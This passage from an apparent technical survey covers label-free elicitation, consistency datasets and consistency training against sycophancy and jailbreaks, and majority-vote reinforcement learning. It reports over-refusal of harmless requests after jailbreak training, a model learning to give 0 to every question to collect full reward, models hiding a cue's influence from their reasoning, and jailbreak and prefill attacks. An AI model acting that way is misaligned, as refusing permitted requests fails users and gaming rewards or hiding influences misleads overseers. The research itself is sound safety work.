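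After ICM had labelled a training set, the researchers trained the same model on those labels and tested it on new examples. In the GSM8K task, the model judges solutions to school maths problems. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. In Alpaca, the model chooses the more helpful and harmless of two responses. In the fourth task, it reads two blog posts and decides which one a man wrote.

| Task | CCS | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on ICM's labels | Trained on reference labels |
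|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Author's gender | – | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The reference labels are known answers, except on Alpaca, where one person labeled each question. ICM came within about a point of the known answers and beat the human labels on Alpaca.

The blog task represents work that models do better than people. Five annotators reached only 60% accuracy on a sample of 100 pairs, although their labels were perfectly consistent. The model trained with ICM reached about 80%.

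To show a limit of ICM, Wen and colleagues wrote a test in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing. The model had no basis for connecting a poem's quality with the sun, so making its labels consistent with one another could not reveal the researchers' arbitrary preference.

The researchers also tested ICM at commercial scale. ICM labelled which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest, and the researchers trained a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet on those labels. They used this reward model to train one assistant, and trained a second with a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-quality human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average, though the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

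This result is less independent of human judgment than it may seem, because the production reward model for Claude 4 Opus assigned the scores. When the two reward models were tested directly, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average. It reached 66% on two difficult sets of questions where most other models scored close to chance.

### How much of the improvement comes from logic?

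Wen and colleagues ran ICM without its logical rules. Results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse, but on Alpaca the search almost always gave every claim the same label, which makes each label very easy to predict from the others. They conclude that mutual predictability is the main reason for ICM's success, and that the logical rules mostly prevent this kind of collapse.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues reached a different view in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026). They first showed the model a few examples with random labels, which is almost the simplest method possible. They then tried bootstrapping, in which the model labels some examples and reads these labelled examples as a guide for labelling more. After each round, software removed the contradictions. For example, if several solutions to a maths problem gave different answers, only the answer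 the model was most confident in could count as correct.

The table shows what share each method recovered of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on correct labels. The ranges are across datasets.

| Method | Examples in the prompt | Repeated fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with contradictions removed | 83–100% | 91–99% |

On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within a percentage point of its performance with correctly labelled examples. Because random labels contain no information about which answers are right, much of the gap must come from the model not knowing what kind of answer to give.

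Shrivastava and colleagues consider bootstrapping and consistency the most useful parts of ICM. The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because bootstrapping uses other labels to choose each label and so tends to increase mutual predictability without measuring it. On Alpaca and GSM8K, however, using simple logical rules to remove contradictions from the model's first guesses and then training on the result worked almost as well as training on correct labels.

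The TruthfulQA result needs correcting because, according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the software that enforced consistency used the known answers to decide which responses to group together. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that isn't a national capital, and the responses include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The rule required all four to receive the same label. A model that can identify Rome as a capital could then mark Saint Petersburg as wrong without any information about it. This leak of the answers probably doesn't explain the whole result, since accuracy fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues removed the rule.

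The researchers also had trouble reproducing ICM. Using the published code and settings, they saw label accuracy on Alpaca rise to about 75% and then collapse to about 46% before the algorithm finished 256 examples. An overseer without the correct answers wouldn't have known when to stop. The run took hours on four high-end chips, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples from the same dataset in about 40 minutes. On the blog task, the untrained model scored about 75% in their tests, ten points higher than Wen and colleagues had reported, which left little room for any method to improve it. A stray space at the end of the original prompts may explain part of the difference.

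All these experiments used about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, correct labels improved accuracy by a further ten points or so, while the label-free methods gained less, and in most cases nothing. Some fell to 50–55% accuracy. Training on a small set mostly helps the model use knowledge it already has. A large set of correct labels can also add new knowledge, which labels taken from the model itself can't do.

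### When truth isn't the most obvious pattern

Standard test sets make the task easier than it would be in practice because truth is usually the most obvious pattern in them, they contain about as many true claims as false ones, and every question has an answer. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues built tests without these advantages. They evaluated CCS, other probes, and bootstrapping. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it requires much less compute and its labels are about as accurate.

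In the first group of tests, the methods could pick up on another feature instead of the truth. The researchers took pairs of right and wrong maths solutions and added a sentence saying that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than five points when one solution had extra punctuation, and less than two when its tense was changed, probably because such features are less salient to the model.

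More natural features caused worse problems. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the statements' accuracy. When the task was to identify sexually explicit online comments, every method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. Clear prompts were not enough to keep the model from following a more prominent pattern.

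The second group of tests used unbalanced data. An overseer looking for sabotage may have thousands of harmless examples and few or no harmful ones. Canavan and colleagues tested this with sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, the only method with an AUROC above 0.75 was a probe trained on simple labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, so the balance of the commands didn't affect it. It scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model. Imbalance didn't always hurt performance. On maths problems, CCS worked as well or better when every training solution was wrong, but clearly worse when every one was right.

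The third test mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A good method should give the maths extreme scores and the opinions middling ones. The researchers measured how much of the spread in scores came from the maths. The ideal is close to 100%, and a method that is equally confident about both gets 50%. Every method got below 60%, although some could separate right from wrong maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, adds that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

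Canavan and colleagues tried three remedies. The first combined up to 256 probes, in the hope that some would pick up the truth. Each new probe got a weight of 1 if it agreed with the probes already in the group on more than half the examples, and −1 otherwise. The second added labelled easy examples to the CCS loss, so that the probe had to fit both those labels and the logical rule on the harder questions. The third also combined probes, but used the easy examples to set their weights.

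Both ideas sometimes helped. Some groups of probes followed the facts instead of the politics in the first set of tests, but they failed to separate explicit comments from toxic ones. With the larger model, the probe trained only on number comparisons did better on the malicious commands than any of the combinations.

These failures would be hard to notice, because developers use label-free methods where they have no labels for testing. Checking even a few examples helps, if someone can do it. A method that is only guessing has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 of 20 yes-or-no questions right, so 20 labels would probably have exposed the failure on the sun poems. Labels would be less useful against a method that follows political leaning if the people who check them share that leaning.

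### Coherence as regularisation

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain why any of this works. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set:

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

In their example, 30% of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody has it on only one. The other 70% divide equally among four combinations of other sauces, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, at 17.5% each. A model that answers the two questions separately won't choose mayonnaise for either food, because 35% of people choose mustard for burgers and 35% choose ketchup for fries, compared with 30% for mayonnaise. But mayonnaise on both is the most common pair, with a coherence of log₂ 0.3, or −1.74, compared with −2.51 for mustard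 and ketchup.

Coherence, with the minus sign removed, is the number of bits needed to record the answers using the most efficient code for that model. Answers that follow from a few general principles need fewer bits than unrelated ones. Choosing the most coherent set is therefore a form of regularisation, the standard way to favour simpler explanations when many fit the data.

Qiu and colleagues prove that coherence limits how misleading a score on labelled examples can be. If a set of answers has coherence χ and someone checks N randomly chosen answers, then with probability 1 − δ:

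|true accuracy − accuracy on the N answers| ≤ √((−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

If a set of answers takes 100 bits to describe and δ is 0.05, the two accuracies can differ by at most 32 percentage points with 1,000 labelled answers and by at most 10 with 10,000. Without labels, the bound gives no guarantee.

Their main theorem concerns which model should measure coherence. It shows that the best choice is the model whose probabilities come closest to the process that generates the true answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that in practice this means a pretrained language model, because it has learned from the largest sample. The theorem has several conditions:

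- It still assumes some labelled examples.
- It covers only the unluckiest outcomes, where δ is extremely small.
- It shows that this choice gives the best guaranteed minimum accuracy, which doesn't mean the best accuracy in a typical case.
- The order in which the model reads its earlier answers must not affect their total probability, which is only roughly true of real models.

ICM has no labelled examples, so the theorem doesn't directly explain its success. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that pretraining takes the place of labelled examples, because the model has already learned many correct answers. They give an argument for this but don't prove it.

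ICM also optimises a slightly different quantity from coherence. Coherence scores each answer given the ones before it, while ICM's mutual predictability scores each answer given all the others, so two answers can support each other circularly. Suppose only 1% of people had mayonnaise on both foods and the other four combinations had 24.75% each. Given one mayonnaise answer, the other is certain, so the pair gets a perfect mutual predictability score of 0. Given mustard or ketchup on one food, each of the two is 50% likely on the other, so those pairs score −2. ICM would choose the 1% answer if it relied on mutual predictability alone. Maximising coherence would not, because coherence also includes the low probability of the first mayonnaise answer. The same circularity explains why giving every claim the same label can score so well on mutual predictability.

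In a small experiment, Qiu and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B answer 100 maths questions repeatedly, each time using its answers to other questions as examples. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%, and on separate questions it rose from roughly 30% to 40%. The best round in each run averaged 45.9% and came about halfway through, but identifying it required the correct answers. The method was designed to make the model's answers more coherent, but in early runs the model sometimes settled on answers that were coherent but wrong. To prevent this, the researchers drew half of each round's answers from the model as it was at the start.

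The theory also depends on what the pretrained model has learned. The model's probabilities reflect what people write, so a widely shared mistake can be as easy for it to predict as a fact. Shrivastava and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt that such methods would draw superhuman knowledge out of a very capable model. The results on TruthfulQA, a dataset of common misconceptions, are some evidence that a model can tell popular errors from the truth, but the leak in that dataset makes the 90.9% result weaker evidence than it appears.

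## How are consistency datasets and training penalties built and tested?

ICM and bootstrapping search a model's existing answers for a consistent set and train on it. A developer can also train against inconsistency directly, by collecting inputs whose outputs should be related in a known way and adding a penalty to the training objective when the outputs break that relation. A faulty pair of inputs teaches the model a mistake, and a model's outputs can satisfy many relations even if they carry no information about the subject.

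### Making a dataset

The developer first chooses a consistency relation to test. ParaRel, which Elazar and colleagues built in 2021, tests whether a model gives the same answer to differently worded versions of a factual query. BECEL, which Jang and colleagues built in 2022, also covers negation, symmetry and transitivity. Novikova and colleagues describe one standard way to build such datasets, which is to generate more questions from an existing test using templates or rewriting rules. The test sets in their survey range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of examples.

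Software then generates the related inputs. The simplest tool is a template, a sentence with gaps for names and other details. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) describes 12,000 sentence pairs made from eight templates, covering facts such as capital cities and abilities such as jumping. The sentences in each pair differ only in a negation word such as "not" or "never", so any change in the model's output must come from the negation. But a model trained on such sentences may learn the sentence patterns instead of how negation works.

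A knowledge base can supply relations that a template can't. If it records that a poodle is a kind of dog, software can generate the entailment pair "Rex is a poodle" and "Rex is a dog". *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) built test items from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and YAGO, a database of facts, and used a language model to filter them.

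Language models can also write the related inputs. This produces more varied sentences, but a model can change the meaning without anyone noticing, for example by rewriting "Few students passed" as "A few students passed".

The developer therefore has to check that the relation holds. Even inserting "not" doesn't always produce a reliable denial. If "All the tests passed" is paired with "All the tests did not pass", the second sentence may mean that none passed or that only some did. Such a pair causes one false alarm in a test, but in training it pushes the model towards a wrong answer. If people check 100 random pairs and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all pairs are faulty. A dataset of 100,000 pairs could still contain nearly 3,000 faulty ones.

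The last step is to divide the data into a training set and a test set, with all versions of a fact in the same set. If "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is in the training set and "Spain's capital is Madrid" is in the test set, the model may pass the test by remembering the fact. The test still covers only relations that the model has trained on. To find out whether the model has become more consistent in general, the developer has to keep some relations out of training entirely, for example by training on paraphrases and negations and testing on entailment.

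### A current dataset for negation

In October 2026, Yoon, Lim and colleagues presented a dataset of 105,048 examples in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They took questions from six existing benchmarks on facts, logical reasoning and images, and made four negated versions of each by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". They assessed whether each negated question was grammatical, unambiguous and a true negation of the original. Half of the examples are for testing, 40% for training and 10% for validation (checking progress during development).

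The relation requires that when a question is negated, the answer changes but stays in the same category. For "What is not the capital of Spain?", "Paris" is a good answer and "Madrid" is a bad one. Without the category requirement, a model could pass by answering every negated question with an unrelated word such as "banana".

| Model | Original questions answered correctly | Of those, answer changed under negation | Of the changed answers, same category |
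|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (text questions only) | 39.3% | 28.9% | 87.2% |

Eight models gave the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. They did so more often when their confidence in that answer was higher, although being able to identify the answer should make it easier to avoid. Gemma 3 27B changed its answer more often than either commercial model, even though it could identify fewer of the original answers.

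People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so some models may treat the "not" as a mistake and answer the ordinary question. These rates may therefore overstate how badly models handle negation in normal text. The dataset also tests only one relation, so a good score after training on it would not show that a model had become more consistent in other ways.

### Three forms of training objective

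Pres and colleagues describe three ways to build a relation into training. Let L be the ordinary objective, such as predicting the right answer, and let φ be 0 when a group of answers is consistent and −1 when it isn't. Training then tries to maximise one of these:

- **Hard constraint:** L, using only versions of the model whose average φ is 0
- **Weighted penalty:** L + λ × the average φ
- **Nearest consistent distribution:** L − the distance between the model's answers and the closest set of probabilities that satisfies the relation

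The published version of the last formula adds the distance instead of subtracting it, which would push the model away from consistency.

A hard constraint is difficult to impose on a large network, because nobody knows which settings of its billions of parameters satisfy a relation for every input. The developer can get a similar result outside the network by asking the model only for the probability p of a claim and reporting 1 − p for its denial. The reported answers then never conflict, but the overseer can no longer test the model's consistency, because the model is never asked about the denial.

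A weighted penalty, or consistency regulariser, is easier to use. A common-sense choice is (p + q − 1)², where p is the probability given to a claim and q the probability given to its negation. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.5, the penalty is 0.3², or 0.09. Its gradient, the rate at which it rises as either number rises, is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers both numbers equally. If nothing else affects them, they settle at 0.65 and 0.35. If the claim is true, 0.8 was the more accurate number, but the penalty lowers it by the same amount as the 0.5.

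In a real network the two probabilities may move by different amounts, because the same weights produce both and a probability near 0 or 1 is harder to shift than one near 0.5. This difference does not depend on which answer is right.

Fitting to the nearest consistent distribution gives a different result. "Nearest" here means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the model answers in separate sessions, it will accept both statements 40% of the time, only the claim 40%, only the negation 10% and neither 10%. Only the cases where it accepts exactly one statement are consistent. The nearest consistent distribution keeps those two cases in the same 4 to 1 ratio, so the claim gets a probability of 80% and the negation 20%.

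The table compares the results using squared error, as in the earlier forecasting example.

| | Claim | Negation | Total error if the claim is true | Total error if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Squared penalty | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.845 |
| Nearest consistent distribution | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.28 |

The squared penalty reduces the error slightly whether the model's more confident answer is right or wrong. The other method keeps that answer and changes the less confident one, which greatly reduces the error if the confident answer is right but increases it if not. This second method is therefore preferable only when the model's confidence predicts its accuracy well.

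The KL distance in this example is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. This equals the semantic loss discussed by Richardson and colleagues, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's answers satisfy the relation. Semantic loss also penalises uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 are coherent and have a squared penalty of zero, but yes-or-no answers drawn independently from them would conflict 48% of the time, giving a semantic loss of 0.65. Semantic loss therefore suits settled facts better than forecasts.

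The weight λ sets how strong the penalty is relative to the standard loss. Suppose the claim is labelled true. The standard loss, −ln p, pushes p up with a strength of 1/0.8, or 1.25, while the squared penalty pushes it down with a strength of 0.6λ. With λ = 1, p rises and q falls, so training on a label for the claim also changes the model's answer about its negation. With λ = 3, the penalty is stronger at first and makes the model less confident in a correct answer.

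A fixed weight may also be too weak to change a confident mistake. Yoon and colleagues therefore use an objective that requires a larger shift under negation when the model is more confident in its original answer. They report that this reduced negation failures and damaged general abilities less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

Training on consistency alone is risky because a model can avoid contradictions by giving very cautious answers. Pres and colleagues suggest training for helpfulness at the same time, or adding consistency training afterwards with a limit on how far the model can drift.

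### Teaching a model to ignore irrelevant cues

Most recent work on consistency training concerns a simpler relation, that adding something irrelevant to a prompt should not change the answer. This work mainly targets sycophancy and jailbreaks. A sycophantic model agrees with the user's stated view even when that view is wrong. A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request, for example as role-play, to get an answer the model would normally refuse to give.

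Each method compares either a clean prompt with a version that contains a cue, or several versions with one another. The methods differ in which part of the model's behaviour they match across the prompts.

| Method | What training changes | What it is matched to | Measure of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | The answer to the prompt with the cue | The model's own answer to the clean prompt | Cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting text |
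| ACT | Activations passed from layer to layer | The same activations on the clean prompt | Squared distance |
| MLPCT | Activations inside the feed-forward blocks | The same activations on the clean prompt | Cosine distance, based on the angle between them |
| AttCT | How much attention each word gives to earlier words | The attention pattern on the clean prompt | Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of KL |
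| OPCT | Probabilities of the words in the model's latest answer | A frozen copy's probabilities for those words on the clean prompt | KL divergence |
| RMCT | How often a behaviour appears | A shared target rate for all the related prompts | A reward for moving towards the target |

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced BCT. The model first answers an ordinary question. Software then adds a cue to the question, such as a remark that the user prefers option A, and trains the model to give its original answer. This doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, but if the original answer was wrong, the model learns to repeat it.

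Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, proposed ACT, which works on the model's internal state while it reads the prompt. For a word at position t and a layer l, the loss is the average of:

‖h(prompt with cue) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

Here h is the activation in the model being trained and h₀ is the activation in the original model. Training keeps h₀ fixed because otherwise the network could reduce the loss to zero by making all its activations identical. The researchers apply the loss only to the words both prompts share at the end, because matching every position made training unstable.

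Before training with this loss, they tested the idea by copying the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B while it read the prompt with the cue. This raised the share of cases in which it avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%. ACT reached 64%, so training reproduced less than half of the improvement.

The next table compares the two methods on five models. The first number in each cell is how often the model avoided a wrong option the user suggested, and the second is its accuracy on the unaltered questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

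| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% / 61.0% | 61.7% / 61.6% | 64.0% / 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% / 76.9% | 80.0% / 78.7% | 82.4% / 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% / 65.9% | 74.0% / 66.0% | 73.3% / 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% / 81.4% | 79.5% / 82.3% | 80.1% / 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% / 90.3% | 89.2% / 89.1% | 86.7% / 87.8% |

Both methods raised the Gemma models' scores by about 10 to 15 points, usually without reducing their accuracy. Gemini had less room to improve. BCT raised its score by about three points, while ACT raised it by less than one and lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points.

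BCT depends on fresh answers from the model itself. When Irpan and colleagues instead trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, it became more sycophantic and its MMLU accuracy fell to 66.4%.

### Newer versions

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added MLPCT and AttCT. It measured sycophancy by how much the cue changes the answers. If a model chooses a wrong option 20% of the time when the user suggests it and 6% of the time otherwise, the effect is 14 percentage points. Averaged over five models, AttCT reduced this effect to 1.9% of its original size and MLPCT reduced it to 19%, both better than BCT. On a second test, which added cues to MMLU questions, ACT did best and left 3% of the effect.

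The paper reports that every trained model stayed within 0.02% of its original score on samples from two general tests. On a sample, a difference that small might be less than one question, so the intended figure may be two percentage points.

Training with one of the three methods that match internal states also reduces the losses of the other two, so the three seem to work in much the same way. BCT works differently. Irpan and colleagues found that it made the internal states on the two prompts less alike, even as the answers became more alike. Similar answers therefore don't prove that the model processes both prompts in the same way.

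A weakness of BCT is that it trains on answers written in advance. When someone uses the model later, each word follows from what it has just written, which may already have started to go along with the user. On-policy consistency training (OPCT), which Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, proposed, trains on the model's current answers instead. The model answers the prompt with the cue, and a frozen copy that sees only the clean prompt assigns a probability to each word of that answer. For the word yₜ, the difference is:

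δₜ = log P(yₜ | prompt with cue) − log P_frozen(yₜ | clean prompt)

Both probabilities also depend on the words already written. If the model gives a word a probability of 0.6 and the frozen copy gives it 0.1, δ is ln 6, or about 1.79, and training makes the word less likely. If the frozen copy gives the word a higher probability than the model does, training makes it more likely.

Across three models, sycophantic answers fell from 15.4% to 8.1% with OPCT and to 11.2% with BCT, while accuracy on questions without the cue hardly changed. Effects on other abilities were more mixed. After sycophancy training, gpt-oss-20b lost 15 to 35 percentage points on tests of science, maths and following instructions with BCT, but no more than about 7 with OPCT. The BCT losses are much larger than in the earlier study, which used different models and turned off Gemini's reasoning, so a developer can't assume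 that one model's result will hold for another. OPCT also takes more compute because it needs new answers at every step.

Han and colleagues trained another model to search for jailbreaks that work against OPCT, and OPCT stopped about 99% of its attempts. It is unclear how much better this is than BCT, because the paper's figures for BCT conflict. BCT stopped 87% according to the abstract, but according to the introduction the attacker got past it for 87% of harmful requests, and the results section gives an average of 5%.

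Some questions have no clean version. For example, a political question may have two common framings, neither of them neutral. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose RMCT for such cases in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. They sample 128 answers to each version, count how often a chosen behaviour appears and reward the model for moving towards a common rate. If a model agrees with a proposal 70% of the time in one framing and 30% in the other, the developer can aim for the average, 50%, or the lower rate, 30%, but the method doesn't show which rate is right.

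RMCT also leaves the model freer to mention the cue in its reasoning. BCT trains on answers generated from a prompt without the cue, so they never mention it. A model trained on them could learn not to mention a user's hint while still being influenced by it.

All these methods depend on the model already behaving well in some cases. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only examples in which the model refused the plain request, because otherwise they might have trained it to be consistently unsafe. Africa and Mani (2026) tested deliberately misaligned models because of the same concern, in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*.

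### Passing without knowing anything

A model that answers "true" to everything passes every paraphrase check and fails every negation check. Other simple strategies also do well on some relations. The table gives the share of checks that each strategy would pass.

| Strategy | Paraphrase | Negation | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "true" to everything | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Guess "true" or "false" at random | 50% | 50% | 75% |
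| Give everything a probability of 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Give the opposite of the right answer | 100% | 100% | Fails if only the second statement is true |

Testing several relations can expose a model that always gives the opposite of the truth. If Rex is a terrier, such a model will answer that he is a poodle but not a dog. Paraphrase and negation checks would never reveal this, but an entailment check would, because every poodle is a dog. A model that gets its facts wrong but reasons correctly from them can still pass all three.

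Some relations are easier to satisfy by chance than others, so Richardson and colleagues adjust their scores in the same way as Mancoridis and Hitzig. A model whose answers satisfy a relation with probability 0.8 scores 0.6 on paraphrases, where random guesses pass half the time, but only 0.2 on entailment, where they pass 75% of the time. Richardson and colleagues found that current pretrained models did poorly on their tests, and that larger models satisfied some relations less often than smaller ones.

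This correction removes the advantage of random guessing, but a model that always answers "true" still scores a perfect 1 on paraphrases and entailment. It scores −1 on negation. An average could hide this failure, so developers should report each relation separately.

A training loss can be trivial too. In a prefill attack, someone writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely", so that the model continues with a harmful answer. Gautam and colleagues found that these attacks provide almost no training signal for methods that match internal states. The prompt before the inserted words is the same with or without the attack, so its activations already match. BCT, which trains on the reply itself, eliminated the attacks in their tests.

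### Reporting accuracy and refusals

A model can also achieve a low violation rate by refusing to answer. The invented figures below are for a test of 100 question pairs, run before and after consistency training.

| Result for each pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | 50 | 30 |
| Both answers wrong | 20 | 10 |
| Answers contradict each other | 30 | 6 |
| Model declines to answer | 0 | 54 |

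The drop in the violation rate from 30% to 6% overstates the improvement. The rate is 13% among the 46 pairs that the model still answers, and the number of pairs with two right answers has fallen from 50 to 30. Readers can easily see this if the developer reports all four rows.

Irpan and colleagues saw a similar result when they trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist jailbreaks. BCT reduced the success rate of one set of attacks from 67.8% to 2.9%. But on a set of requests that look harmful and aren't, the model answered only 73.1%, down from 98.1%. With ACT, it still answered 95.2% of these requests, but 52.2% of the attacks succeeded. The researchers expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce unnecessary refusals, but they didn't test this.

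The measurements contain errors. An AI judge decided whether each reply to a harmless request was a refusal, and it agreed with the researchers on only 79% of 104 replies. The researchers had chosen difficult cases, so agreement on ordinary ones was probably higher.

### Testing on relations the model hasn't seen

A test is better evidence of general consistency when it differs more from the training. Han and colleagues tested sycophancy on new questions in the same format as the training data. Their test of safety awareness was more demanding because the training and test questions came from different areas of safety. In training, the frozen copy received a safety fact, such as the danger of whole cherry tomatoes for toddlers, and the model learned to give similar answers without it. For two of the three models, OPCT did better than training on answers written in advance, and for the third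 it did equally well. On harmless questions, one model's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81 because it had begun refusing some of them.

Training against one problem sometimes helps with another. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to train Gemma 3 27B against jailbreaks, and the effect of sycophantic cues fell to 42% of its original size. But on their jailbreak test, attacks succeeded 49% of the time before training and 51% after. Since training improved the model's behaviour on a different problem but not on the intended one, it is hard to say what the model learned.

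In the original BCT experiment, Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to resist one kind of bias. Biased reasoning fell by 86% on new tasks with the same bias, but by an average of 37% on other kinds of bias. A developer who had tested only on the same bias would have greatly overestimated how far the training generalised.

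## When does training for consistency make a model worse?

Consistency training pushes a model towards one answer, which helps only if that answer is better than the ones it replaces. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is wrong in 60% of its samples. The majority of three samples is wrong about 65% of the time, because all three are wrong in 21.6% of cases (0.6³) and exactly two are wrong in 43.2% (3 × 0.6² × 0.4). A developer who trains on the majority answer is therefore more likely to teach the mistake than one who trains on a single sample, and larger votes increase that likelihood further.

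| Samples in the vote | Majority wrong, if 60% of samples are wrong | Majority wrong, if 40% of samples are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 31 | 87% | 13% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, give a general version. If the chance of a right answer is below one half by at least γ, the majority of m samples is wrong with probability of at least:

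1 − e^(−2mγ²)

More samples make the vote more stable, but they can't correct a wrong majority. The votes also don't show which column of the table a question belongs in.

A real dataset contains some questions that the model usually gets right and others that it usually gets wrong. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on each of 70 questions and 40% of the time on each of 30 others, so its average accuracy is 54%. If training makes it always give its majority answer, its accuracy rises to 70%. But it now gets the other 30 questions wrong every time, when it used to get them right 40% of the time.

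### Rewarding agreement with the majority

In 2025, Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which the model answers each question many times and every answer that matches the majority earns a reward. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a result in which this training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, from 66.4% to 85.2%. Both figures measure majority votes over 64 samples, so on many problems a wrong majority must have become a right one. The arithmetic above treats each question separately, so it doesn't allow for this change.

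Part of the explanation is that a wrong pseudo-label still produces some correct rewards, which *TRUER* (2026) calls the "lucky hit" effect. Suppose the right answer is 5, and ten samples contain three 7s, two 5s and five other numbers, all different. The most common answer, 7, is wrong, but the five other numbers correctly earn no reward, so half of the rewards are correct. These correct rewards disappear as the model becomes more consistent. If the samples are instead nine 7s and one 5, all ten rewards are wrong.

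Wilson and colleagues offer a second explanation. Each training step adds up the changes from a whole batch of questions and applies the total to the same weights. In the models they measured, with batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A single wrong label therefore does little harm, but many can do harm if they push the weights in the same direction.

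If the wrong labels push the update in unrelated directions, their combined effect grows only with the square root of their number. Going from 16 questions to 256 then makes the useful part of the update 16 times as large but the error only four times as large. If the wrong labels share a direction, the error grows as fast as the useful part, and a larger batch doesn't reduce its share of the update.

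In five models with up to 8 billion parameters, training updates based on majority votes on average pointed in the same direction as updates based on known answers. Reversing 30% of the correct rewards at random didn't change the direction, but reversing the same share according to the length of the response did. Training on known answers still produced a more accurate model than training on majority votes. The researchers also expect majority votes to fail on widely held misconceptions, because those errors are shared.

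A model can also learn a shortcut that earns the reward on every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model that, after 846 steps of training on science questions, gave 0 as its final answer to every question. One question asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a certain concentration. The model correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then answered 0. All its sampled answers were 0, so it received the full reward.

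He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested several rewards that depend only on the model's own outputs, such as agreement and confidence. Performance rose and then fell with all of them. The timing depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices, and the method worked best when the model's initial confidence was a good guide to correctness. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse, even when all the model's initial preferences were wrong. That result is hard to reconcile with Wilson and colleagues' prediction that errors will build up if training repeats the same questions.

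An overseer who doesn't have the correct answers may not notice when training stops improving accuracy. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked Qwen2.5-7B as it trained on competition maths problems. The share of samples that agreed with the majority kept rising, but accuracy didn't rise with it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities were much more common on harder questions. It also describes how rewarding a wrong majority answer makes it more frequent, which gives it a larger majority in the next round. Eventually the right answer may stop appearing in the samples, and then no method of choosing among them can recover it.

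### Attempts to prevent collapse

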